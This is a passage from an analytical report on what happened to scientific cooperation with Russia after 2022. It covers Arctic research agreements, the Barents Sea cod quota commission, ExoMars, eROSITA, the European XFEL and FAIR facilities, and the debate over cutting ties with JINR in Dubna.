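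| What a field scientist needs | What each government promised |
|---|---|
| Entry and exit for people, samples and equipment | "Best efforts" to facilitate it |
| Use of stations, transport and storage | "Best efforts" to facilitate access to civilian facilities |
| Access to land, coast and sea | To facilitate it, consistent with international law |
| Data | To support open access to descriptions of the data, and encourage open access to the data themselves |

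Article 1 defines "facilitate" as following the necessary procedures and deciding quickly, so a government that promptly refuses a visa could argue that it has kept its promise. Article 10 makes every obligation subject to each country's laws, regulations, procedures and policies, so an instruction from a ministry may be enough to override an obligation. The work also depends on available resources under Article 11, and Article 15 leaves disputes to direct negotiation.

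Before the agreement took effect, John Farrell, the executive director of the US Arctic Research Commission, wrote that some people doubted whether it would improve cooperation, because it had several "escape clauses" (Farrell 2017).

After the invasion, governments used this freedom, and fieldwork in Russia mostly stopped. The Japan Times (2023) describes three researchers who lost access. One had planned to spend the summer of 2022 in Siberia studying how climate change affects Russia's rivers and Arctic sea ice. Dmitry Nicolsky, a geophysicist in Alaska who studies permafrost, kept in touch with some Russian colleagues at first, but the contact faded and they stopped exchanging information. Florian Stammler, an anthropologist in Finland, could not return to the reindeer herders he had long studied in north-eastern Siberia.

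The agreement's members created another weakness in 2019, when they decided that whichever country chaired the Arctic Council would also host the meetings that review the agreement. Russia therefore became the host in 2021, with large plans for developing the agreement. When the seven other Arctic states paused their work in the Council, these meetings stopped too, although the agreement was legally independent of the Council.

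Like CERN's agreements, this one renews every five years, but a party can also leave at any time on six months' notice without ending it for the others. The deadline for giving notice before the first term ended was in November 2022. Three months later, Koivurova and Shibata still described the agreement as in force for all eight states, but not implemented. The second term ends in May 2028. Renewal prolonged promises that governments could set aside, unlike at CERN, where it protected real work with Dubna.

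### Measuring the loss of Russian data

*Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change* (López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues, *Nature Climate Change*, 2024) estimates how much the loss of Russian stations matters. It compares how well stations in INTERACT, the largest network of research stations in the far north, represent the Arctic's land with and without the Russian ones. The study covers 60 station locations north of 59 degrees, 17 of them in Russia.

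No one has measured the whole Arctic, so the team used eight climate models to describe it. They compared eight properties, such as air temperature, precipitation, snow depth, soil carbon and the amount of vegetation. For each property they calculated D, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F(stations) − F(Arctic)|

Here F is the share of locations below a given value. Suppose 60 per cent of the Arctic's land has an average temperature below −10 °C, but only 40 per cent of the stations are on such land. The gap at that temperature is 0.2, and D is the largest gap at any temperature. If D is zero, the stations have the same distribution of temperatures as the Arctic's land.

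Even with all its Russian stations, the network had too many stations in warmer, wetter and snowier places and too few where vegetation and soil hold a lot of carbon. Without the Russian stations, it became markedly less representative on almost every property. It lost about half of its stations in the boreal zone, the belt of northern forest, and had none left in Siberia's vast taiga.

To show how large this was, the team also calculated D between today's Arctic and the Arctic that the models project for 2096 to 2100. For precipitation and vegetation, a scientist who relied only on the stations outside Russia would see an Arctic that differs from the real one by about as much as almost 80 years of climate change would alter it. This does not mean that climate forecasts are now 80 years out. The projection assumes very high emissions, so the loss of the Russian stations would look even larger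 compared with a milder scenario.

The study's models are uncertain, and their coarse grid can miss some of the variation in conditions near a station. The study also measured only potential coverage, since the stations do not all record the same things in the same way.

Its main assumption, that the Russian data would all disappear, has held up fairly well. Conway reports that by May 2024 all the Russian bases in an international Arctic monitoring network, nearly a third of the total, were offline. Some may still be recording, but outsiders can't see their data. Russia has also withheld oceanographic and weather data that it considers sensitive, and some Western funders no longer allow work with Russian experts. *Science at Stake* (Andreeva 2023), which draws on interviews with Russian researchers, describes few openings even for contact between individual scientists.

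### How the cod assessment left ICES

Fisheries scientists also lost their usual forum, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which has 20 member states and promotes research on the living resources of the North Atlantic. Norwegian and Soviet scientists had worked together through ICES since the 1950s.

On 30 March 2022 the delegates to the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) voted 18 to 1, with one abstention, to suspend all Russian delegates, members and experts from its activities. Several governments had told their scientists to avoid any meeting with Russians. ICES said it wanted essential experts to keep taking part, and it evidently expected to lose more of them if Russia stayed than if Russia was suspended.

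ICES is governed by a 1964 treaty that gives every member a seat and a vote. Members can lose their rights if they fail to pay for two years, but the treaty has no other clause on suspension. Koivurova and Shibata leave open whether the vote to suspend Russia was lawful. In practice, the treaty protected Russia less than the Ottawa Declaration did, because ICES can take most decisions by majority.

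| Body | Legal basis | How it decides | What happened with Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Council | Declaration | Consensus | Others stayed away, but experts returned online in 2024 |
| Council of the Baltic Sea States | Declaration | Consensus | Others suspended Russia, which withdrew in May 2022 |
| ICES | Treaty | Mostly majority | Members suspended Russia in March 2022 |
| Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement | Treaty | Consensus | Russia took full part in the first conference, in November 2022 |
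| Joint Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Commission | Treaty | Agreement of both countries | Both still set quotas every year |

The Central Arctic Ocean agreement is meant to prevent unregulated fishing in the high seas around the North Pole. Its ten parties include China and the European Union. One participant told Koivurova and Shibata that its online meetings in 2022 went ahead "as if nothing has happened". But Russia contributed only sporadically to the scientific discussions.

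Norway and Russia still needed an estimate of the Barents Sea cod stock, so their scientists moved the work out of ICES and into a group of their own. That group now advises on the cod quota, and in June 2026 it recommended an increase for 2027, as Skeie reported. The move was possible because the scientists already knew each other, the fish and the methods. It probably weakened the review of the work, since experts from countries with no stake in the quota no longer check it in the same way.

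### From survey to quota

The Joint Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Commission rests on two treaties, of 1975 and 1976. It sets the total catch for each shared stock, divides it and coordinates the research behind it. Turning a survey into a quota takes several steps:

1. Research ships survey the Barents Sea. Scientists trawl at many points, count and measure the fish, and read their ages from growth rings in their ear bones.
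2. The scientists add figures for the commercial catch, also broken down by age.
3. They use both sets of data to estimate how many fish of each age are alive, and how many of them are old enough to spawn.
4. They apply a management rule that both governments have already approved. The rule sets how heavily the fleets may fish a stock of that size, and this gives the recommended catch.
5. The commission negotiates the final quota in the autumn and shares it out.
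6. Each government divides its part among its own fishing companies.

The third step relies on some simple arithmetic. This year's six-year-old cod are last year's five-year-olds, minus those that died. Fisheries scientists write this as

N(next year) = N(this year) × e^−(M + F)

where N is the number of fish in one age group, M is the rate of natural deaths and F is the rate of deaths from fishing. If M is 0.2 and F is 0.4, about 55 per cent of the group survive the year. Without any fishing, about 82 per cent would.

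The same arithmetic makes cheating harder. If one country caught far more than it reported, later surveys would tend to find fewer fish than predicted. The check is rough because natural deaths vary and surveys contain errors, but it works much better when both countries share their data.

The fourth step makes the talks less political. The governments argue about the rule once every few years, when nobody knows exactly what it will mean for next year's catch. After that, a government that wants a bigger quota has to explain why it is departing from a formula it approved.

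### Why each country loses if the other overfishes

Young cod grow and feed in Russian waters, then move into Norwegian waters to spawn (Brown, 2026, *The Teetering State of Norwegian-Russian Management Cooperation of Northeast Arctic Cod Stocks*). Fewer adults would reach Norway a few years later if Russian trawlers caught too many young fish, and fewer young would grow up in Russian waters if Norwegian boats caught too many adults. Overfishing by either country would eventually reduce its own catch as well.

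For this reason Norway has long let Russian vessels fish in its waters, where they catch larger fish and leave the small ones in the east to grow. Banning them as a sanction could push the Russian fleet back to catching young cod, which would reduce Norway's future catches.

Each country also needs the other's data. Norwegian surveys alone would miss many of the young fish that will make up future catches, and Russian surveys alone would miss many of the spawners. Neither country can buy this information elsewhere, whereas American companies could gradually take over some of Russia's tasks on the Space Station.

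The arrangement began in a period of high tension. By the mid-1970s overfishing had brought the main stocks to their worst state since the Second World War. In 1976 Norway and the Soviet Union claimed overlapping zones in the Barents Sea, and in January 1977 they began negotiating over the disputed area. That month Norway arrested a secretary in its foreign ministry for spying for the Soviet Union and expelled six Soviet diplomats. In June crews from Soviet gunboats in the disputed area boarded Norwegian fishing boats. The two governments still reached a deal that year.

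Conway, who tells this story, credits the deal's narrow scope. It covered fishing and left the boundary unsettled. Norway also refused Soviet attempts to include the status of Svalbard, its Arctic archipelago. But in 1977 Norway's government was more worried about what the Soviet navy might do without a deal than about fish.

### Quota talks under sanctions

In November 2022, eight months after the invasion, the commission agreed on the quotas for 2023 in an online meeting. The talks had moved online before the war, and the two delegations did not meet in person between 2019 and 2026.

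Norway also kept three ports, Kirkenes, Båtsfjord and Tromsø, open to Russian fishing vessels. Very few other European ports still admit them. Like the Space Station and ITER, the fisheries cooperation needed an exception from measures that cut most other ties.

In July 2025 Norway narrowed that exception by joining EU sanctions against two Russian fishing companies. Their ships lost access to Norwegian ports and territorial waters, and Norway said it would not renew their licences to fish in its economic zone. Russia threatened to retaliate. That year's negotiations did not end until just before Christmas, and the new quotas were due to start in January.

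Russia then signed, although Norway had not reversed its decision. Geir Hønneland, a researcher at Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute, told Bye that this was the most important point about the agreement. The cod quota for 2026 was the lowest since 1991. Sharing a shrinking stock is harder than sharing a growing one, so the series of cuts agreed during the war is stronger evidence that cooperation worked than the increase that followed.

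The latest round went more smoothly, with the delegations meeting in Istanbul on 19 October 2026 and reaching an agreement by the end of the week. The cod quota for 2027 rises by 14 per cent to 325,000 tonnes, the first increase in six years, and the haddock quota rises by 18 per cent to 180,000 tonnes. The two sides also approved a joint research programme for 2027 and extended the management rules for both stocks, according to *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год* (Sedova, 2026).

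Norway's fisheries minister, Marianne Sivertsen Næss, said the two listed companies had again made the negotiations difficult. *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the countries are still in conflict over access to ports and fishing grounds. They also have to hold separate talks in the first half of 2027 on how to calculate the quotas they exchange. These exchanges date from the 1980s, when the Soviet Union traded some of its cod and haddock for species found only in Norwegian waters.

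Russia has not stopped giving fishing rights to the companies that Norway sanctioned. On 1 December it gave rights for 2027 to firms that had invested in new ships and processing plants. The recipients included Murman Seafood, one of the two sanctioned companies, according to *Russia Divides Its Barents Sea Cod Quota* (Teige, 2026).

A month before the Istanbul meeting, Brown wrote that political and natural pressures were combining into a "perfect storm" for the cod. The quick agreement makes that look too gloomy for now, and a Russian fisheries institute thinks the joint quota could reach 400,000 tonnes by the end of the decade. But Brown is right that the arrangement is vulnerable. More sanctions listings would shut more Russian ships out of Norwegian waters, and Russia might eventually gain little from the deal.

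### What kept the fisheries commission going

Norway's wish for calm relations in the north probably explains the survival of joint fisheries science better than money or treaties do. Norway has long experience of dealing with Moscow, and as chair of the Arctic Council it led the way in bringing Russian experts back. The cod fishery is worth nearly $3 billion a year, but Western countries gave up much larger trade with Russia after 2022. The treaties of 1975 and 1976 do not explain the survival either, because the science agreement of 2017 was also a treaty and did little.

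Norway's caution cannot be the whole reason, because Finland kept up similar arrangements. Finland and Russia share rivers and lakes along their border, and a joint commission under a 1964 treaty still met in October 2022. The members cancelled its 60th anniversary celebration, moved the meeting online and kept the agenda to the basics. Their technical staff kept exchanging water data. Finland, Norway and Russia also kept sharing water-level records for Finland's Lake Inari, whose level Russia regulates with a dam on its side of the border.

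Countries that share a cod stock or a lake still have to set next year's catch or decide how much water to release through the dam, even when political relations are bad, and a bad decision soon hurts people on both sides. Losing the permafrost records may do more harm in the long run, but that harm is slow and spread across the whole world. Fishing fleets can keep working when a Siberian station stops sending data, so a government can cut off such research without angering an industry at home.

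## Projects that ended despite heavy dependence: ExoMars and shared research facilities in Germany

Norway and Russia still count cod together, partly because each needs the other's data. The European Space Agency (ESA) also needed Russia for its ExoMars mission. In early 2022 it had a finished Mars rover and no way of getting it to Mars without Russia, but it suspended the mission three weeks after the invasion and ended the partnership in July. Germany also stopped working with Russia on a telescope already in orbit and at two large research facilities that Russia partly owns.

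### A finished rover and no rocket

The ExoMars programme began with a joint launch in 2016, which put an orbiter around Mars but lost a test lander, according to Universe Today's *ExoMars is Back on Track for Mars in 2028*. The next mission was to land Rosalind Franklin, a rover with a two-metre drill for finding traces of ancient life. Russia had developed the rover's landing platform and was to launch the mission on a Proton rocket from Baikonur, according to *European Space Agency suspends Mars rover launch on Russian rocket*. The launch had already slipped from 2018 to 2020 and then to September 2022.

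Russia was apparently also responsible for supplying the rover's radioisotope heater units, which use heat from radioactive decay to keep its interior from freezing. NASA later took over this job and others that had been Russia's.

Russia also depended on Europe. The Russian company Lavochkin developed the descent module, but a Spanish company made the computer that would control the flight, landing and work on the surface (eoPortal). By April 2022 the rocket, carrier module, descent module and rover had all passed their flight readiness reviews (ESA, 2022), and the partners only had to assemble and launch them.

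At a meeting in Paris on 16 and 17 March 2022, ESA's ruling Council unanimously acknowledged that the launch could not go ahead that year and told the director-general, Josef Aschbacher, to suspend the cooperation, according to ESA's *ExoMars suspended* (2022). DW's *ESA won't go to Mars this year* (2022) reports that Aschbacher called a September launch practically and politically impossible, and that the agency said "Mars will wait". The Council also ordered a quick industrial study of the alternatives, so it suspended the mission before it knew what replacing Russia would cost.

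In April ESA also gave up its work on three Russian Moon missions, Luna-25, -26 and -27. It called the invasion and the sanctions "a fundamental change of circumstances", a phrase that echoes one of the grounds on which the Vienna Convention lets states leave a treaty. This disrupted ESA's plans much less than the end of ExoMars cooperation did, because ESA had already secured a place for its lunar drill on a NASA-led commercial mission and was buying another flight for its navigation camera.

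Aschbacher announced the end of the Mars partnership on 12 July because the war and sanctions had continued, according to SpaceNews. Rogozin, still head of Roscosmos, threatened to stop cosmonauts from using a European robotic arm on the Space Station. ESA left the decision about the rover's future to a meeting of its member states that November, according to ESA's *Cancelled* (2022).

### The price of replacing Russia

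ESA's member states decided to continue the mission without Russia. ESA expected a European lander to take three or four years to design and build. Spacecraft can leave for Mars only about every 26 months, so a delay of a few months in building the lander can postpone the launch by two years.

In April 2024 ESA gave the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space a €522 million contract, and the following month NASA agreed to supply several of the missing parts, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA’s Mars Rover to Launch Aboard SpaceX Falcon Heavy in 2028*. In March 2025 Airbus won the job of building the landing platform (ESA, *ExoMars Rosalind Franklin rover will have a European landing platform*, 2025).

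| Part of the mission | Supplier before the invasion | Supplier now |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Russia, on a Proton rocket | NASA, on a SpaceX Falcon Heavy |
| Landing platform | Russia, with European electronics | Airbus in Britain, under Thales Alenia Space |
| Braking engines for the platform | Russia, as part of the platform | NASA |
| Radioisotope heater units | Apparently Russia | NASA |

The €522 million is only a rough measure of the cost of replacing Russia, because it includes maintaining and upgrading the parts Europe had already built and excludes everything NASA provides. NASA's Falcon Heavy launch alone will cost $175.7 million, according to Payload's *SpaceX Won A Mars Mission That Might Get Cancelled*.

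The mission was still on schedule in mid-2026, according to *ExoMars Rosalind Franklin Mission (RFM) Update* by Sefton-Nash, Vago and colleagues (2026). They work on the project and have reason to be optimistic, but the hardware is progressing. ESA's *ExoMars rover twin rehearses first drive* (2026) describes how engineers in Turin recently drove a full-size twin of the rover off a mock-up of the new landing platform more than 20 times. The plan is to launch at the end of October 2028 and land on 30 November 2030, according to *Exomars / Rosalind Franklin* (2025) by the French space agency, CNES. NASA's *Rosalind Franklin Support and Augmentation (ROSA) Project* gives the launch date only as "no earlier than late 2028". The break with Russia will have delayed the rover by at least six years.

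NASA, which replaced Russia as ESA's partner, may also withdraw. The White House proposed ending NASA's part in the mission in its budget request for 2027. Congress seems unlikely to cut NASA's budget as much as the White House wants. The administration asked for $18.8 billion for the agency, while a House committee and a Senate subcommittee want to give it $24.4 billion and $24.9 billion, according to Smith, in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026). But neither bill had become law by mid-November, and a larger total does not guarantee money for the rover. Carole Mundell, ESA's director of science, said in 2025 that Europe could make the American parts itself if necessary. If it started now, it would probably miss the 2028 launch.

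### A telescope in safe mode

Unlike ESA's rover, which was still on the ground, the German X-ray telescope eROSITA was already in space aboard the Russian spacecraft Spektr-RG, which launched from Baikonur in July 2019. The spacecraft also carries a Russian X-ray telescope. The German and Russian space agencies had set the terms in a detailed agreement in 2009, according to eoPortal's *Spektr-RG/SRG*, and they funded the mission jointly.

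On 26 February 2022, the day after the German research ministry froze cooperation with Russia, operators put the eROSITA telescope into safe mode, which stopped its observations but kept it intact. It had completed four of its eight planned surveys of the whole sky, according to the Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics' *Statement on the status of the eROSITA instrument aboard Spektr-RG (SRG)* (2022). The institute, which built the telescope, hoped to resume normal operations as soon as possible and kept analysing the data it already had.

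Rogozin wrote in June that Russian specialists "insist that [the telescope's] operation should continue", according to Interfax (2022). DW's *Russia plans to restart German telescope unilaterally* (2022) reported his announcement that Russia would restart it without Germany.

Some of the sharpest opposition came from Russian scientists. Alexander Sergeev, then president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, called the plan "in some ways even risky" because Russia had neither built nor operated the instrument, according to *Russia wants to restart Germany's black-hole searching space telescope*. Lev Zeleny, scientific director of the Russian institute that built the other telescope on board, told state media that all the institute's scientists objected strongly, as quoted by Gizmodo. Rogozin replied that Roscosmos specialists could do the job without damaging anything.

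The restart had not happened by November 2022, when the Max Planck institute began a technical checkout expected to last months. In its second statement of 2022, also titled *Statement on the status of the eROSITA instrument aboard Spektr-RG (SRG)*, the institute confirmed that the telescope had been in safe mode since February. Russia's need for German expertise probably helped protect the instrument from a risky restart, but it did not get the joint survey going again.

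### Two German facilities with Russian owners

Russia has a much more formal position at the European XFEL near Hamburg and at FAIR in Darmstadt. The European XFEL is an X-ray laser in which a linear accelerator brings electrons to nearly the speed of light. Rows of magnets then make the electrons swerve from side to side, which causes them to emit X-ray flashes so short that scientists can follow a chemical reaction as it happens. FAIR, the Facility for Antiproton and Ion Research, is a particle accelerator still under construction.

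Both projects took shape in the early 2000s, when Gerhard Schröder was chancellor and Germany was especially close to Russia (Cramer, *Russia's invasion has upended the politics of Europe's largest research facilities*). Russian money filled a gap at the XFEL after the 2008 financial crisis, when countries including Spain and Italy reduced their promised contributions. For each facility, the partners signed a convention between states and set up a German limited company to build and run it. Russia's rights therefore rest on both a treaty and company shares.

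| | European XFEL | FAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Russian shareholder | Kurchatov Institute | Rosatom |
| Share of construction costs in the convention | 23.1 per cent, about €250 million | 17.3 per cent, about €178 million |
| Later figure | 27 per cent | 17.45 per cent, or €252.8 million |
| Condition in early 2022 | Operating | Under construction |
| What stopped | Experiments by scientists from Russian institutes | Orders for Russian parts |

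Bernd Ebeling, the XFEL's press chief, gave the later figure for the XFEL in a 2024 interview for T-invariant's *Non-free laser on free electrons*. The figure for FAIR comes from *Umgang mit Mehrkosten im Rahmen des Projekts Facility for Antiproton and Ion*, the German federal government's reply to questions from the opposition in parliament.

The XFEL's managing directors announced on 2 March 2022 that they would suspend agreements with Russian institutions "while respecting the mandatory legal obligations". Three weeks later the facility stopped accepting applications from those institutions. T-invariant reports the case of Egor Pritotsky, then a laser physicist in Russia, who wanted to use the X-ray flashes to study materials for optical computing. He discussed his group's plans with the facility in an online meeting on 23 February, the day before the invasion. The group never sent its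 application and later broke up. He now teaches in the United Arab Emirates. As at CERN, Russians employed by institutes in other countries can still take part in experiments.

On 17 March, FAIR's European shareholders other than Russia froze all current and planned activities with Russia, according to FAIR (2022). The facility then cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers under EU sanctions and reordered the parts, mainly in Europe. FAIR says other manufacturers can make everything it needs.

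### Who pays for the missing partner

Russia kept paying for the XFEL after the facility had shut out Russian institutes. In 2023 the Kurchatov Institute provided €38.7 million of the €145.7 million operating budget, or nearly 27 per cent, according to the XFEL company's entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2024).

Since 2024, a new formula has based each country's contribution partly on how much its scientists use the laser. Scientists at Russian institutes cannot use it, so the Russian share fell to about 17 per cent. On the 2023 budget, that would be about €25 million, some €14 million less than before, and the other shareholders have to make up the difference. Much of it probably falls on Germany, because the Hamburg laboratory DESY is the majority shareholder and the federal government pays for most of the operation, as the Bundestag's *Öffentliche Finanzierung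 der Forschungseinrichtung* (2026) indicates.

In March 2023 Germany and the state of Hesse offered about €518 million extra to finish a first stage of FAIR, which raised the facility's total budget to about €3.3 billion, according to GSI's *Council decides about progress of the FAIR project* (2023). The federal government covers €449 million of the extra money. Only part of the increase makes up for the loss of Russian support, because construction costs had also risen for other reasons. Even if Rosatom had paid none of its €252.8 million share, that would account for only about half of the extra money, although replacement parts may have cost more than the originals.

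When FAIR opens, somebody else will have to cover Russia's share of the running costs if Russia does not pay. The German government had put that share at €41.6 million a year, according to a Bundestag paper. The opening date is uncertain because a large fire at the neighbouring GSI laboratory forced FAIR to postpone its trial operation, as heise online's *Particle accelerator FAIR* reported. The federal and state governments are splitting the cost of the damage 90 to 10, according to the Hessischer Landtag, Hesse's parliament.

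### A seat without the work

Russia is still a shareholder in FAIR. The facility says on its website that the convention and the company agreement with Rosatom remain valid, and that independent lawyers currently see no grounds for excluding Russia under international or company law. This has drawn public criticism in Germany. The XFEL still listed Russia among its partner states in a press release that the science news service idw carried in 2025.

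These stakes did not protect the joint work because they gave no right to take part in it. XFEL shareholders vote on the company's affairs and help pay for them, but the facility allocates research time free of charge on scientific merit, so Russia cannot claim hours at the laser in return for its money. Ebeling gave this as the reason the XFEL owes Russia no compensation. This answer serves the company's interests, and Pritotsky had understood that Russian scientists had a quota. But although a country's share affects what it pays, nothing in the rules, as Ebeling described them, lets a shareholder demand experiments.

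At FAIR, the work consisted of parts ordered from Russian suppliers under separate contracts. The facility could cancel those contracts without affecting Rosatom's shares.

ITER's members also had to keep Russia, but an exemption in the EU's sanctions let Russian parts keep arriving. The exemption did not name FAIR or the XFEL. Russia has kept its place in all three projects, but ITER is the only one where it still does much of its former work. Its participation in the two German facilities is now mostly formal, and it was still helping to pay for the XFEL when its own institutes could not use the laser.

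### Immediate harm and delay

These cases show that heavy dependence on a partner does not by itself prevent a break. Much depends on how soon a break would cause damage and whether anyone can stop the work safely.

In some projects, one partner's exit would quickly endanger people or wreck a working machine. The Space Station is the clearest example, since nobody can shut it down with a crew on board and restart it six years later. In other projects, an exit would leave people and equipment safe but cause delay and extra expense. ExoMars needed Russia at least as badly as the station did, but its rover could be stored on Earth while Europe looked for another rocket.

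eROSITA is a harder case because it was a working machine, and Germany stopped it within two days of the invasion. But its operators could park it in safe mode. They lost observing time and took some risk with an instrument left idle for months, but they did not lose the telescope. A machine in operation is therefore not enough to hold partners together if they can pause it without destroying it.

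The XFEL could keep running because it was already built and did not need Russian institutes to operate. FAIR was unfinished, but other factories could supply its parts.

Delay is also easier for politicians to accept because its consequences come later. ESA's Council suspended ExoMars in March 2022, and the €522 million contract came two years later. A government that had abandoned the Space Station would have had to explain within days what would happen to the crew.

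The distinction does not predict every outcome. A missing Russian magnet would only have delayed ITER, yet Russia remained in the project. When a break would only cause delay, governments can decide either way, and the law, their other interests and how angry they are can influence the choice.

### How much was simply Europe's choice?

A simpler explanation for all four endings is that European governments wanted to break with Russia and could do so alone, whereas they could not end cooperation on the Space Station alone. On this view, the kind of dependence hardly affected whether a project ended.

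Much of the evidence supports this. ESA's member states voted to suspend ExoMars without needing Russia's consent. The German ministry froze cooperation a day after the invasion, too soon for anyone to have weighed the technical consequences for each project. *Germany switches off black hole telescope on Russian satellite, halts space cooperation* reports that the telescope, eROSITA, was shut down directly after that decision. Russia wanted eROSITA to keep working and went on funding the XFEL.

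In April 2022, three months before ESA ended ExoMars, the EU exempted intergovernmental space programmes and ITER from one of its bans. ESA still had to consider its members' other sanctions, but the exemption suggests that European governments had some room to save the mission if they had wanted to.

However, the same governments treated projects differently. In the statement that suspended ExoMars, ESA said that the Space Station was operating normally and that its main goal there was to keep the crew safe. Europe could have given notice to leave the station too. The comparison is imperfect, because leaving would have hurt NASA more than Russia and the station would have carried on. Still, a wish to punish Russia cannot explain why Europe stopped one joint space project and kept the other at the same meeting.

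Russia also broke off work on its own initiative, withdrawing its staff from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana, where Russian Soyuz rockets launched European satellites. ESA had to put five government launches on hold, including two for the Galileo navigation system and one for the space telescope Euclid. The main effect was to delay satellites that were still on the ground. But Roscosmos kept its cosmonauts on the Space Station.

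## The arguments for and against cutting scientific ties

European governments chose to end joint work with Russia on ExoMars and to shut Russian institutes out of the XFEL laser, and scientists still disagree about whether such breaks are right. They disagree about how far a Russian institute should be held responsible for its government's actions, and about whether contact between scientists does any political good.

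### Rectors and their staff

After the invasion, dozens of Russian university rectors published a letter supporting it. Critics argue that a rector speaks for the institution, so these universities share responsibility for the war and foreign scientists should not run joint projects with them. Orlova (2026), who heads the Russian science outlet T-invariant, writes in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* that the letter confirmed what foreign universities had said when they cut ties.

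The best reply is that rectors do not speak for their staff. Orlova also reports that more than 9,000 Russian scientists signed an open letter against the war in February 2022. Security officers still press them to withdraw their signatures and threaten them with dismissal or prosecution.

This argument defends individual scientists better than it defends their employers. A university that trains weapons engineers helps the war effort whatever its physicists privately think of the war. CERN's rule reflects this distinction because it excluded people based on their employer rather than their nationality.

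Some Ukrainians reject the distinction between individuals and institutions. In Science|Business' *China becomes Russia’s biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties*, Olga Polotska, who runs the National Research Foundation of Ukraine, says that even collaboration between individuals is unacceptable, because Russian researchers belong to Russian institutions and are "part of the system". By that standard, someone who signed the anti-war letter and kept a job in Moscow is as unacceptable as the rector. This seems unfair as a judgement of guilt, but it is easier to defend as a working rule for a country under attack, which cannot investigate every possible co-author.

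### What the Dubna documents show

A second argument for cutting ties is that joint work on dual-use research, which has both civilian and military uses, can help Russia's military. This assumes that Russian partners gain skills or technology from the work, that some of these reach weapons makers, and that the weapons makers could not easily get them elsewhere. Hryn'ova, the Ukrainian physicist who wants CERN to end its cooperation with JINR, the institute in Dubna, tried to document this for JINR in her 2026 study.

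Hryn'ova used the annual research plans that JINR has put online since 2007, which list projects and partner institutions. She combined these with annual reports, a brochure for industry, news from local websites and a 2022 history of the town co-written by its first mayor. She then looked up the partners in OpenSanctions, a public database of sanctions lists.

Raduga, which designs cruise missiles, and the plant that builds them are across the Volga from JINR. Both are under sanctions. One of their missiles, a Kh-101, hit the Okhmatdyt children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024. The study documents several kinds of link between JINR and its neighbours.

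| Link | What the documents show | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Town affairs | JINR and Raduga start a joint housing scheme with another local firm | 2021 |
| Training | JINR staff teach at Dubna's university, and Raduga hires 10 per cent of its graduates | 2009 |
| Computing | JINR's plans name the missile plant, and later Raduga, as participants in its computing project | 2012 and 2016 |
| Testing | JINR tests detector electronics at Raduga, with a military representative supervising | 2014 |
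| Drones | JINR works on a hydrogen-powered helicopter drone with a company from the Sistema group | 2023 |
| Other partners | At least 80 of 212 Russian partners are under some country's sanctions | 2026 |

The last figure depends heavily on Ukraine's own list, which includes 71 of the partners. The EU has sanctioned 20 of them.

These documents are good evidence that the links exist, since JINR and its neighbours published most of them and had no reason to invent a connection with a missile factory. They cannot show what knowledge was shared or whether it improved a weapon. Hryn'ova writes that JINR's long cooperation made the recent rapid improvements in missiles and bombs possible, but this is an inference. Raduga was designing cruise missiles decades before JINR's staff began teaching at the local university, and most of the direct links with Raduga in the table predate the invasion.

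The research plans may also overstate some links. Hryn'ova herself warns that many foreign institutions on JINR's lists do not know that JINR counts them as collaborators, and some of the Russian institutions listed may not know either. The plans could also miss the most important cooperation, because classified work would not appear in a public document.

Hryn'ova's study includes no response from JINR, but it quotes the institute's charter, which says that the institute's results may be used only for peaceful purposes. A defender of cooperation could add that CERN publishes its physics openly, so Raduga's engineers can read it anyway. But people who build detectors and run large computing systems also learn skills that never appear in papers, and Hryn'ova worries about this kind of skill.

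A laboratory does not need proof that working with a partner has helped improve a missile before it limits that partner's access. Ukraine's sanctions of August 2025 are defensible because a government at war can likewise reasonably act on a serious risk. The evidence supports caution about hands-on technical work much better than it supports the claim that JINR made particular weapons possible.

A supporter of scientific cooperation can still see a case for cutting ties with JINR. Gerson Sher spent half a century promoting American cooperation with Soviet and then post-Soviet scientists, much of it at the US National Science Foundation. He told Physics Today that he believes "passionately" in cooperation as a tool of diplomacy, but that JINR "should be boycotted" if Putin was talking with its scientists about how they could help the war effort.

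Sher's condition matters because only part of what Putin discussed at JINR is known. According to Hryn'ova, drone research was presented as a successful industrial use of basic science at the meeting Putin chaired there in June 2024. That is close to what Sher had in mind, but it is not an explicit request for weapons. Sher also expects relationships to resume when the war ends, so he sees a boycott as less harmful than do people who fear a permanent split.

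### Does a partnership imply approval?

Critics also say that joint work makes a Russian institution look respectable. DiXi Group, the Ukrainian think tank, argues that science depends on trust and that cooperating with an aggressor undermines it. One of its examples is the International Atomic Energy Agency's review missions, which assess whether a country is ready for nuclear power. It says the advice of missions with Russian members often correlates with the country later choosing Russian technology. This could reflect a serious conflict of interest, but countries that already lean towards a Russian reactor may also be more willing to accept Russian reviewers.

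JINR's work in occupied Ukraine is a clearer example. The institute owns a resort near Alushta in Crimea, where its young scientists' association held its latest annual event in June 2025. Hryn'ova found that JINR's event websites and proceedings regularly describe the resort as being in Russia. JINR's plans also include projects with Russian-controlled institutions in Donetsk and Crimea. Russian authorities set up some of the Donetsk institutions under the names of Ukrainian ones that had moved elsewhere. One project in Sevastopol received money from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

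A defender of cooperation can answer that working with someone does not imply approval. Germany stayed in the G20 with Russia, and nobody took this as support for the invasion. But Germany could not remove Russia from the G20, whereas a laboratory can choose its partners. An institute in occupied Donetsk may also take part in a JINR project without the agreement of the foreign physicists who join it. CERN could ask JINR to stop working with the institute as a condition of renewing their agreement, which would be a narrower remedy than ending it.

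### A channel between enemies

Hannes Jung and other scientists created the Science4Peace Forum in spring 2022 to argue for keeping ties. *Science4Peace* (Ali, Barone and colleagues, 2025), a submission to the planners of European particle physics, sets out the forum's position and calls scientific collaboration "a precious bridge between geopolitical blocs". CERN brought former enemies together after the Second World War, and during the Cold War the HERA accelerator in Hamburg hosted scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states.

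These examples show that scientists from hostile countries can work together. Their contact matters politically only if it also carries messages or makes governments behave better, and Ali and colleagues give no case in which it did either.

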